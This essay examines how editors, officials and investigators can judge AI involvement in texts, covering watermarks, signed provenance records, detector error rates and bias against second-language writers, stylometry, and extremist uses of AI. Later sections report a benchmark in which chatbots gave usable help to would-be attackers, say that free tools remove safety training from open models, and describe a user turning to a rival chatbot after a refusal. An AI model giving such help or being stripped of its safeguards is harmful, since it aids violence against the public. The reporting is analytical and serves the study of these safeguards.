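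Finding no mark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose 9% of letters are AI-written, half of those come from tools that leave a mark, and a detector catches 80% of the marked ones. A letter that passes the check still has a 5.6% chance of being AI-written.

A detected watermark is stronger evidence, but it supports only a fairly narrow conclusion. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported the company's warning that proofreading alone might trigger the mark. Two days later, Anthropic explained that a few corrections to grammar and punctuation might not be enough to register. Both statements can be true because detection depends on how many words Claude chose.

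A watermark reflects an AI system's choice of words, regardless of whose argument the text makes. If the care worker writes her objections to bus cuts in Polish and has Claude translate them, her letter will have a strong mark because Claude chose every English word, although every reason in it is hers. If Petrie asks Claude for three arguments against the gas ban and then writes the letter herself, it will have no mark. A newspaper therefore can't use a watermark to find out whether any claim, source or reason first came from an AI system, and might suspect the care worker instead of Petrie.

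Someone could send a watermarked text without having used AI. If Petrie quoted several paragraphs from a leaflet that Claude had written for a campaign group, a detector might find the watermark in the quotation. An editor should check which passages are watermarked before concluding anything about the signer.

### Signed records attached to files

Companies can also attach a record to a file instead of hiding a pattern in its words. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose supporters include Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specifies how software can record where a file came from and what has happened to it. The software adds a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If someone alters the file or the record, the signature no longer matches.

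A valid signature is much firmer evidence than a watermark because checking it doesn't require estimating probabilities. The signed record can also contain more detail, such as which program edited an image and when. But the signature covers only what the signing software recorded. If Petrie typed a chatbot's words into a program that signs documents, the record could accurately show that she had used the program but omit the chatbot.

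The larger problem for letters and op-eds is that plain text has nowhere to store such a record. When someone copies three paragraphs from a signed PDF into a newspaper's submission form, the record stays in the PDF. C2PA lists text among the formats that don't support embedding and suggests storing the record in a separate database. Readers would then need a way to find the right entry for a printed letter. The EU code requires signed metadata for images, audio, video and PDFs, but not for free-form text.

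Version 2.4 of the standard has since added a partial solution, which lets software encode the record as invisible characters in the text. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* says that these characters survive copying and pasting. But they are lost in some ordinary changes of format and when a newspaper prints the letter. Anthropic attaches signed records to image files and relies on its watermark for text.

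### Records of the writing process

A record of how someone wrote a text could provide evidence that the finished wording can't. Many word processors keep earlier versions of a document. If Petrie's file shows that she began with a list of points, tried two openings and spent an hour on the paragraph about indoor air, an editor has good reason to think the work was hers. If 600 polished words appeared at once, the editor has reason to ask where they came from, though Petrie might simply have drafted the letter in another program.

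Such histories helped expose the hurried editing at *The Wire by Acutus*, but only because the anonymous news site had left its records public. Writers with something to hide won't normally share theirs.

Process records are therefore most useful to honest writers who need to defend themselves. Jonathan Alpert, the psychotherapist whose *New York Times* essay a detector attributed largely to AI, could use drafts to support his denial if he kept them. But even a complete typing record shows only when the words were entered, not what other material the writer was using. Requiring such records from everyone would also expose false starts, private notes and the names of people who gave advice, which is a lot to ask of someone writing about a low-stakes subject such as bus timetables.

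AI companies could instead store everything their models write, or a condensed fingerprint of it, and let others search for matches. The EU code makes this optional. If a company also kept users' requests, the records could in principle show whether Petrie had supplied the argument or asked for one, which no watermark can do. Dathathri and colleagues object that this needs scale and coordination and raises privacy concerns, because a company has to store and search all its users' interactions. The privacy concern is serious for political writing, since the same database would reveal what people had asked about candidates, abortion or their employers before they decided what to say in public.

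### How detectors judge unmarked text

AI-text detectors work without the cooperation of AI companies. Some use a language model to estimate how probable each word is given the words before it, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Others, including the commercial detector Pangram, are trained on large collections of human and AI writing and classify new texts by their resemblance to each.

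Unlike a watermark's z-score, a detector's score doesn't come with a known error rate, so researchers have to measure errors on texts they are sure people wrote, usually ones from before ChatGPT. A plagiarism checker can show an editor the original passage, but as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, an AI-text detector gives only a verdict and a score, so neither the editor nor the accused writer can cross-check the result.

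Readers sometimes try to detect AI help themselves from turns of phrase, with even less evidence. Pachal (2026), in *The Druckenmiller op-ed proves AI detection was never the point*, describes deleting dashes from his own prose so that nobody would think a chatbot had written it. He then cites an analysis showing that, among the major models, only Claude still uses long dashes more than people do, so deleting them had made his writing more like ChatGPT's.

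The companies that sell detectors report very low error rates. Pangram Labs put its false-positive rate on news articles at about 0.001%. An independent test by Jabarian and Imas in 2025, which Russell and colleagues cite, found a rate of 0.08%, which is 80 times as high but still only one text in 1,250. When Evanko and Di Natale ran Pangram on 18,467 abstracts of cancer papers submitted before ChatGPT's release, it flagged 40. An editor who acted only on scores of at least 0.9 out of 1 would have made seven mistakes instead of 40.

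Pangram claims that the latest version of its detector, Pangram 4, catches over 99% of AI text with a false-positive rate of 0.004%. Huang and colleagues tested that version on scientific writing with a lot of mathematics. They had AI models rewrite passages from papers of 2019 to 2021 to fit the rest of each paper. In text extracted from PDFs, Pangram 4 caught 69% of the ordinary prose and 32% of the mathematical proofs written by the most advanced models. The company had excluded mathematical prompts from its own evaluation, so the two results don't contradict each other.

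Much of the shortfall came from Pangram's cautious settings. When Huang and colleagues adjusted the threshold to allow a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Pangram caught 87% of the prose and 66% of the proofs. They were also introducing a rival detector, which did better on both. Pangram probably does much better on op-eds, since they contain few equations. But editors can't assume that an accuracy figure for one kind of writing applies to another.

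### Polished and mixed texts

Detectors have most trouble with texts that people and AI systems wrote together, which are the usual case in opinion pages. Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with a competitor, GPTZero, on 1,000 newspaper articles. GPTZero's label matched Pangram's for 98.4% of the articles that Pangram labelled as human-written, but for only 78.4% of the 500 that it labelled as AI-generated. Russell and colleagues think the two programs probably treat mixed texts differently.

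A flag also does not show what kind of help the writer had. Evanko and Di Natale, for example, could not tell a generated abstract from one that AI had translated or edited.

Light AI polishing can change a detector's verdict. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested detection on human-written articles that AI models had altered slightly. Accuracy was 83.5% on the untouched articles. After 10% polishing, it fell by about 3% to 26%, depending on which model did the polishing. The test classed polished articles as human-written, so flagging one counted as an error, but an editor at a newspaper that forbids AI rephrasing would consider the same flag correct.

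A detector's error rate depends partly on the rule an editor wants to enforce. A newspaper that lets writers polish with AI but not draft with it needs a program that can distinguish the two, and on present evidence none does so reliably. A watermark tends to miss light polishing and a detector may flag it, but an editor can't tell from either result who thought of the argument.

### Errors against second-language writers

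The best-known evidence of bias in AI detectors dates from 2023. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how seven widely used detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but were almost always right about essays by American pupils aged about 13 or 14. The likely reason is that people with a smaller English vocabulary choose more predictable words, which these detectors treated as a sign of AI. The detectors flagged many more of the American essays after the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary. This fits the explanation, although ChatGPT's involvement could itself have contributed to the increase.

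In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents from Wordvice, a company that edits academic English. Each pair consisted of a manuscript by a non-native speaker and the same manuscript after a native speaker had edited it. On documents from 2018 to 2022, which were almost certainly written without a chatbot, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

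Human editing lowered one detector's error rate and raised another's. MAGE wrongly flagged 16.7% of the original manuscripts as machine-written and 7.6% of the edited ones, while Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited ones. The editing should have made little difference if the detectors were measuring only whether a machine had written the text.

The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't show how much of the error was due to second-language English. It also left out commercial detectors such as Pangram, and one of its authors works for Wordvice. Still, it gives editors good reason not to download a free detector and trust the result. A low false-positive rate isn't enough by itself, either. Binoculars wrongly flagged almost nobody in this study, but it caught only about 0.1% of the prose by advanced models that Huang and colleagues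 extracted from PDFs.

Vendors say the bias is limited. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Even if that is right, the bias could still affect people who write to newspapers and councils, because their letters are often shorter than 300 words.

Even an accurate detector would flag second-language writers more often, most likely because writers who find English difficult use AI more. In the cancer journals, Pangram flagged authors at institutions in English-speaking countries less than half as often as other authors. False positives can't explain much of that gap, since Pangram flagged hardly any abstracts from before ChatGPT. So a newspaper that rejected every flagged letter would turn away a disproportionate number of people like the care worker, even if every flag were correct.

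### How many innocent people a detector would flag

The share of flags that are wrong depends on both the detector and how common AI writing is. Suppose officials receive 10,000 letters, of which 9% are AI-written, roughly the share Pangram flagged in American newspapers. Their detector catches 95% of the 900 AI-written letters, or 855. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 91 of the 9,100 letters that people wrote themselves.

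| False-positive rate | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | The same share if only 1% of letters are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 9.6% | 51% |
| 0.08% | 7 | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A detector that is "99% accurate" on human text can be unsuitable for accusing anyone, as the first row shows. If AI wrote 1% of the letters, slightly more than half the people the detector flags would be innocent. The independent test's 0.08% rate is low enough for many purposes, if it holds for letters as short and varied as these.

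These averages are also calculated as if every writer ran the same risk of being wrongly flagged. Suppose 500 of the 9,100 unaided letters come from second-language writers, and the officials use a detector that flags half of them, as detectors did with the TOEFL essays in 2023. It would wrongly flag 250 of these writers and, at a rate of 1%, 86 of the other 8,600. An official who looked only at the overall false-positive rate of 3.7% would not know that most of the wrongly flagged letters came from second-language writers.

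Repeated checks raise the risk further. If errors are independent, someone who writes 50 letters over several years has about a 39% chance of at least one false flag at a false-positive rate of 1%, and a 0.5% chance at a rate of 0.01%. In practice, a detector that mistakes a person's style for AI writing will probably do so repeatedly. An editor might then treat five flags as overwhelming evidence when they are closer to a single repeated error.

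A flag is most useful as a reason to question the signer. An editor will learn more about what Petrie knows by phoning her about her three studies than by running a second detector. Officials with thousands of letters can't question everyone, but they could contact a random sample of signers, flagged and unflagged, and ask whether they recognise the stories sent under their names.

### What proof of AI use leaves unsettled

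Even a perfect check for AI help would leave some questions open. Pachal observes that the argument over Stanley Druckenmiller's column on the bond market continued after he confirmed that he had used AI for it, because people disagreed about whether it mattered. No software could have shown whether he stood by the column or which bonds he owned.

Rachel Antell's letter to California's attorney general, in which software reversed her view of a merger, is a clearer example of the same point. A watermark in it would have looked the same as one in a letter that accurately stated a supporter's view. A signed record might have named the software company, but it would have named the campaign's donors only if someone had chosen to enter them. The attorney general's office would have had to ask Antell to learn that she disagreed with her own letter.

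Finding no AI text does not rule out a hidden contributor either. A perfect detector would correctly report that people had written every word of Wyeth's articles on hormone therapy, but doctors would still not know that the company selling the hormones had chosen the message.

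## What disclosure and provenance can do about extremist texts

Extremists mostly use AI systems to translate, illustrate and repackage existing propaganda. It is much harder to confirm that a chatbot drafted a manifesto, even in the case newspapers and researchers cite most often.

### The Pirkkala manifesto

On 20 May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. Shortly before the attack, he had sent a one-page manifesto to the press. *Prompted to Harm* (Solea, 2025) describes the manifesto as allegedly written with the aid of ChatGPT, but *AI at the Centre* (Baumgartner, 2025) discusses ChatGPT only as a tool the boy used to plan the attack. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* traces the claim to same-day news reports, which said the boy mentioned in the manifesto that he had used ChatGPT for planning.

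A court later convicted him of three attempted murders but imposed no punishment, because a psychiatric evaluation had found him not criminally responsible. According to a summary of Yle's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*, police said he had made hundreds of AI queries before the attack, including some about manifestos. He may have asked for a draft, or only for information about earlier attackers' texts. There is therefore good evidence that AI helped him with planning, but its help with the writing is plausible but unproven.

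Solea thinks ChatGPT may have organised the manifesto's closing checklist and reworded other parts, but that nobody can tell which parts. Even the philosophical labels the boy gave himself might have come from the software. If so, researchers who classify attackers by their stated beliefs could be classifying a chatbot's suggestions. His choice of victims is firmer evidence of his motives, because he acted on it.

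The uncertainty about wording doesn't affect who was responsible for the threat. AFP's *Student stabs three girls in Finland* (2025) quotes a police superintendent who had "no reason to doubt" that the suspect was the manifesto's author.

### Translation, imitation news and "awful but lawful" material

The evidence for less dramatic uses is better. Baele, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reports that supporters of Islamic State have used AI to transcribe and translate statements originally made in Arabic. In 2014 and 2015, the group had needed translators or members who knew the languages. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) reports that the group's Khorasan branch used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024. Far-right users have translated speeches by Hitler and Mussolini in AI-generated videos.

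In most of these cases, people supplied the message and AI changed its language or format. The documented examples are mainly broadcasts, images and posters, but a language model could just as easily give a fringe claim the footnotes and cautious tone of a journal article.

According to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), much of the AI-generated material is hate speech or "awful but lawful" content, because most AI tools are trained not to produce anything illegal. Europol saw jihadists gradually using more AI for propaganda, while violent left-wing and anarchist groups disagreed about whether to use it at all.

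Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, accept that AI makes propaganda cheaper and faster to produce, but doubt that it will recruit many more people. They argue that readers filter messages through existing beliefs and friendships, and that terrorists now have to compete for attention with everyone else's AI output. They also cite an unpublished paper in which the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer observes that jihadists do not appear to be using generative AI at present. That conflicts with Europol's account, unless he mainly means organised groups and Europol mainly means their young online supporters.

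### Whether experts can recognise a fake

Extremist communities use slang, insults and religious references that outsiders often get wrong, which might make AI imitations easy to spot. In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, Baele, Naserian and Katz (2024) tested whether academics could tell such imitations from genuine texts. The participants had published peer-reviewed research on the language of the group being imitated. One survey used paragraphs from Islamic State magazines, and the other used forum posts by incels, men who blame women or society for their lack of sexual partners. Each survey mixed genuine texts with imitations from a language model trained on similar material.

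In the first task, the experts had to say which texts came from the movement, without knowing that AI had written some of them. They attributed the fake Islamic State paragraphs to the group in 87% of their judgements and the genuine ones in 86%, according to CREST's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a guide based on an earlier version of the research. In the second task, the researchers warned the experts that some texts were synthetic. The experts did only slightly better than chance and had little confidence in their answers.

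The second result is more telling, since an expert who doesn't suspect a forgery will naturally attribute a text in Islamic State's style to Islamic State. If the same thing happened outside the survey, an analyst's opinion that a paragraph "sounds genuine" would be almost no evidence that a member wrote it.

The software needed human help to do this, however. The researchers generated thousands of texts, and many were obviously useless. Most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the movement's language corrected details such as inconsistent geography. Longer texts needed more correction, so we can learn about paragraphs and posts from the survey, but little about a complete manifesto. The experiments date from 2022 or earlier, and current models would probably need less help.

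The survey also measured recognition, not persuasion. A text can pass as genuine and leave its readers unmoved, as most genuine propaganda presumably does. The experiments on AI-written policy messages found that the messages could change opinions, but they covered subjects such as drug imports and were read by ordinary adults. Nobody can ethically test whether a text leads people towards violence. Researchers could safely test whether readers find AI versions of mild extremist claims more credible than human ones, and then debrief every participant.

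### How one author can look like many

Medical ghostwriting made a company's message look independent by putting it under a professor's name. Extremists can seldom recruit professors, but they can make a few people look like many.

In 2022 the AI developer Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, an anonymous forum known for racism. He then had a bot add tens of thousands of posts to the board. Baele reports that human users took a long time to work out why their board had suddenly become so popular. In the meantime they received many more replies that reinforced their views. Kilcher was a technology influencer, not a recruiter, but an extremist group could do the same.

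If 50 people write on a board and one bot writes as another 150, a newcomer may conclude that 200 people hold the view. Disclosing the AI would help far more here than on a signed op-ed, because it would show that there isn't a separate person behind each of the bot's posts. Only Kilcher could have disclosed that AI wrote his bot's posts, but a platform can also look for such operations in accounts' behaviour, such as when and how often they post, without judging the wording.

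Supporters can also obscure a group's role in its propaganda. Europol reports that supporters edit branded propaganda to help it spread, and that some prefer user-made material because it is harder for platforms to detect. In November 2025 Spanish police arrested a 31-year-old woman suspected of working official jihadist material into her own productions and sharing them. Viewers may think that an ordinary user reached these views without a group's help. Some of these supporters are probably sincere and act on their own initiative, so they resemble the enthusiastic signer of a campaign letter more than a paid guest author.

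Opponents of extremism could also create false independence. CREST suggests that they might use language models to troll extremist forums more credibly and cheaply, to discourage people from visiting. But an investigator assessing a threat on such a forum would then have more invented people to rule out.

### Why a declaration rule has so little force

Medical journals can refuse an article and universities can threaten to discipline its author, but these sanctions have worked poorly, and most people who write extremist texts aren't subject to them. They can publish without an editor, they have no licence to lose, and many keep spare accounts in case a platform closes the one they are using. According to Europol, the average prison sentence for terrorist offences in EU court cases concluded in 2025 was six years. Someone who risks that is unlikely to worry about a penalty for leaving off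 an AI label.

Many extremist texts aren't signed by a named person. After a bomb damaged the offices of a Greek railway company in April 2025, a group calling itself Revolutionary Class Self Defence used an anarchist website to claim responsibility. The group wanted credit under its collective name, while its members wanted to stay hidden. Investigators needed to know who the members were and whether the claim was true, and it hardly mattered whether a chatbot had tidied the statement.

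The Pirkkala manifesto is unusual because the boy apparently volunteered the name of the AI tool he used. His admission gave the manifesto's first readers no indication of whether he would carry out the attack.

Some movements do have a reputation to protect, at least among their followers. Glazzard and colleagues discuss the risk that a group will seem less legitimate or authentic if it relies on AI. They think the risk is greatest for jihadists, who prize recognised religious authorities and are unlikely to accept an algorithm as one. Proving that a chatbot had written a group's theology might therefore embarrass the group more than a label embarrasses an op-ed writer. Nobody seems to have tested this, and followers might refuse to believe the proof.

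Disclosure rules could also apply to activists who want a mainstream audience. Europol notes that some right-wing extremists avoid openly extreme language in public, partly to win wider acceptance. If one of them submits an op-ed, an editor can ask about AI help and outside interests, as with any other contributor. The answer about outside interests is likely to matter more, since readers of a mild article about asylum policy would want to know that a violent group had commissioned it.

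### Identifying an author by style

Readers have sometimes identified anonymous writers by their prose. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995. He offered to stop if a major newspaper printed his essay against industrial society, and *The Washington Post* published all 35,000 words in September 1995. His brother David recognised the ideas and some unusual phrases, such as "cool-headed logicians", and the family gave the FBI Theodore's old letters and an earlier essay.

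FBI analysts compared these with the published text and found more parallels. In both, for example, Kaczynski wrote that you can't "eat your cake and have it too", reversing the usual order of the saying. The comparison helped persuade a judge to approve a search of his cabin in Montana, where agents found bomb parts and a copy of the essay in April 1996.

Statisticians look for less conspicuous habits. In the 1960s Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied 12 *Federalist* essays whose authorship historians disputed. Alexander Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, while James Madison hardly ever used it. Counts of many such words indicated that Madison wrote all 12. Small words are useful because writers seldom think about them, and their frequency depends little on the subject.

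Writing style is much more useful for checking a suspect than for finding one. If a set of writing habits fits one adult in 10,000, it would fit about 5,000 people in a country with 50 million adults. But if a brother's suspicion already puts the odds that a particular man is the author at even, a match that rare raises them to about 10,000 to 1.

Polishing could weaken such evidence considerably. If a chatbot removed most of the writer's habits and the rest fitted one adult in 100, a match would raise the odds only to 100 to 1. That would still help confirm a named suspect, but the remaining habits would fit 500,000 people.

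Rewriting can also point to the wrong person. If an AI system had modernised an essay by Hamilton and changed every "upon" to "on", the count of "upon" would suggest that Madison wrote it. An analyst who suspects AI help should therefore be as cautious about ruling a suspect out as about naming one.

Some evidence of who wrote a text would probably survive if an AI system only rewrote the sentences, because the argument, examples and grievances would stay in place. David Kaczynski recognised his brother's ideas as well as his phrases. Much less would survive if the system supplied the argument. A text as short as the Pirkkala manifesto, a one-page list, would contain few personal habits even if a person wrote every word.

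### Refusals and account records

AI companies can act without the writer's cooperation, first by training their models to refuse dangerous requests. For *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and about a third of the answers (32%, according to DW) would have given an attacker usable help.

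The headline results concern help with weapons and attacks, so they don't measure how often the models would write propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism asked single questions in English and covered only 26 of the 151 uses it had identified. It considers the results a conservative estimate of the real risk.

Refusal is harder to apply to political writing, because a dangerous person's request can be lawful. Most of Kaczynski's essay is an argument about technology and human freedom. If he had asked a chatbot to improve a few pages of it, little in the request would have distinguished him from a philosophy student. Stricter filters would block requests from some extremists, but also from historians and novelists. Baele notes that users already complain and joke about chatbots that refuse anything remotely connected with violence.

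Account records may be more useful to investigators. Kaczynski's typewriter kept no copy of his drafts, but a chatbot company may hold the user's requests and every version the system produced. Glazzard and colleagues mention that using AI may leave evidence of terrorist activity or give advance warning of it.

A Canadian case shows how this can work, although it concerns a school shooting rather than an extremist text. Jesse Van Rootselaar is accused of an attack in February 2026 that killed five students and a teacher. OpenAI faces lawsuits alleging that it knew from her use of ChatGPT that she was planning the attack and failed to warn the authorities. *OpenAI Says Teen School Shooter Used Grok, Other AI Chatbots* (Mekelburg, 2026) reports that the company asked a judge to keep the chat logs sealed because of the police investigation. The judge refused, and OpenAI then described some of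 the conversations in a court filing.

According to the filing, the teenager asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to compile its memories of her so she could pass them to another AI model. She also wrote that a rival chatbot, Grok, would have done something ChatGPT had refused. OpenAI is defending itself and has an interest in pointing to a competitor, so the messages it selected may not be representative. But they suggest that one company's records can be incomplete, and that a user who is refused may go elsewhere.

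Police usually need a warrant or similar legal authority to demand private records, and they have to know which company to ask. Both requirements are much easier to meet after an attack, when police have a suspect and a device. Before an attack, they depend on somebody reporting a concern, or on the company reviewing its users' conversations and deciding to call the police. Such reviews would give companies a large role in judging political speech, in addition to the privacy problem of storing what everyone writes.

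### Shared databases and open models

Platforms can also remove extremist texts without finding out who or what wrote them. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body with more than 30 member platforms, runs a database of "hashes", short codes calculated from known terrorist images, videos and documents. If one member identifies an attacker's manifesto and shares its hash, the others can find copies without exchanging the document.

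Matching copies of a known file works best when supporters repost the same file after an attack, and less well against new wording. GIFCT (2025) describes generative AI as producing variable responses, so a supporter who asks for ten rewrites of a statement will probably get ten different texts. A code calculated from the original may match none of them. AI translation causes the same problem, because someone has to recognise each new version before platforms can match copies of it.

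European authorities also report material one item at a time. In 2025 they and Europol assessed 81,862 pieces of suspected terrorist content and sent 61,412 referrals to 99 hosting companies. Assessors can judge a post by its content, whether or not AI was involved. But removed material often comes back. Users keep backup channels, so channels reappear after a platform closes them, and no single company can remove everything from a decentralised service.

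Openly downloadable models limit what AI companies can do. People can run such a model on their own computers without an account, so no company holds a record for police to request. The model also doesn't have to add a watermark. According to Tech Against Terrorism, free tools can remove the safety training, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Two models altered in this way complied with 89% and 100% of the benchmark's requests.

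Defenders of open models reply that openness helps researchers develop safeguards. Baele quotes a 2024 paper by Eiras and colleagues, who argued that the risks were not a substantial concern because existing models had limited capabilities. Open models have improved greatly since then. But capability was hardly the main obstacle to producing propaganda even in 2022, when Baele and his co-authors could already produce paragraphs that confused specialists. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test models for terrorist misuse before release and governments to track the spread of altered versions, but it doesn't call for a ban.

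Refusals and records can still help despite these limits, because many people will use the chatbot they already have, as the boy in Pirkkala did. The measures are likely to catch careless individuals more often than organised groups, and most attacks in Europol's figures involved lone actors or small cells.

### Radical opinions and real threats

Extremists share many of their subjects with peaceful campaigners. Europol's account of left-wing and anarchist terrorism lists recurring themes that include opposition to prisons, capitalism, militarism and technology, as well as support for the Kurdish cause. Someone can write passionately about all of these without supporting violence. Calls to abolish prisons are lawful radical advocacy, and people who make them may have good reasons to write anonymously.

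Automatic screening would flag these writers far more often than it would catch anyone dangerous. Suppose a company checks a million requests for help with political writing, and 100 come from people planning violence. A filter that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. If the company passed them all to the police, officers would spend most of their time investigating innocent people, many of whom criticize the police.

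AI involvement would be a poor way to narrow the search because so many people now use chatbots to write. Signs of a plan are more useful, such as a named victim, a date or an interest in particular weapons. The Pirkkala manifesto gave the date, place and intended targets of the attack.

Such details also matter when a text seems too artificial to take seriously. Suppose a school receives an emailed threat with a date and a list of steps, and it reads like a chatbot's answer. Staff might reasonably think that a prankster generated it in a few seconds. But if one in ten threats this specific is serious, and the machine-like style halves that chance, there is still a one in 20 chance that someone intends to carry it out. The school should call the police whether or not a chatbot wrote the threat. If the police then find signs of AI help, they will know which kind of company to ask for the sender's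 records.
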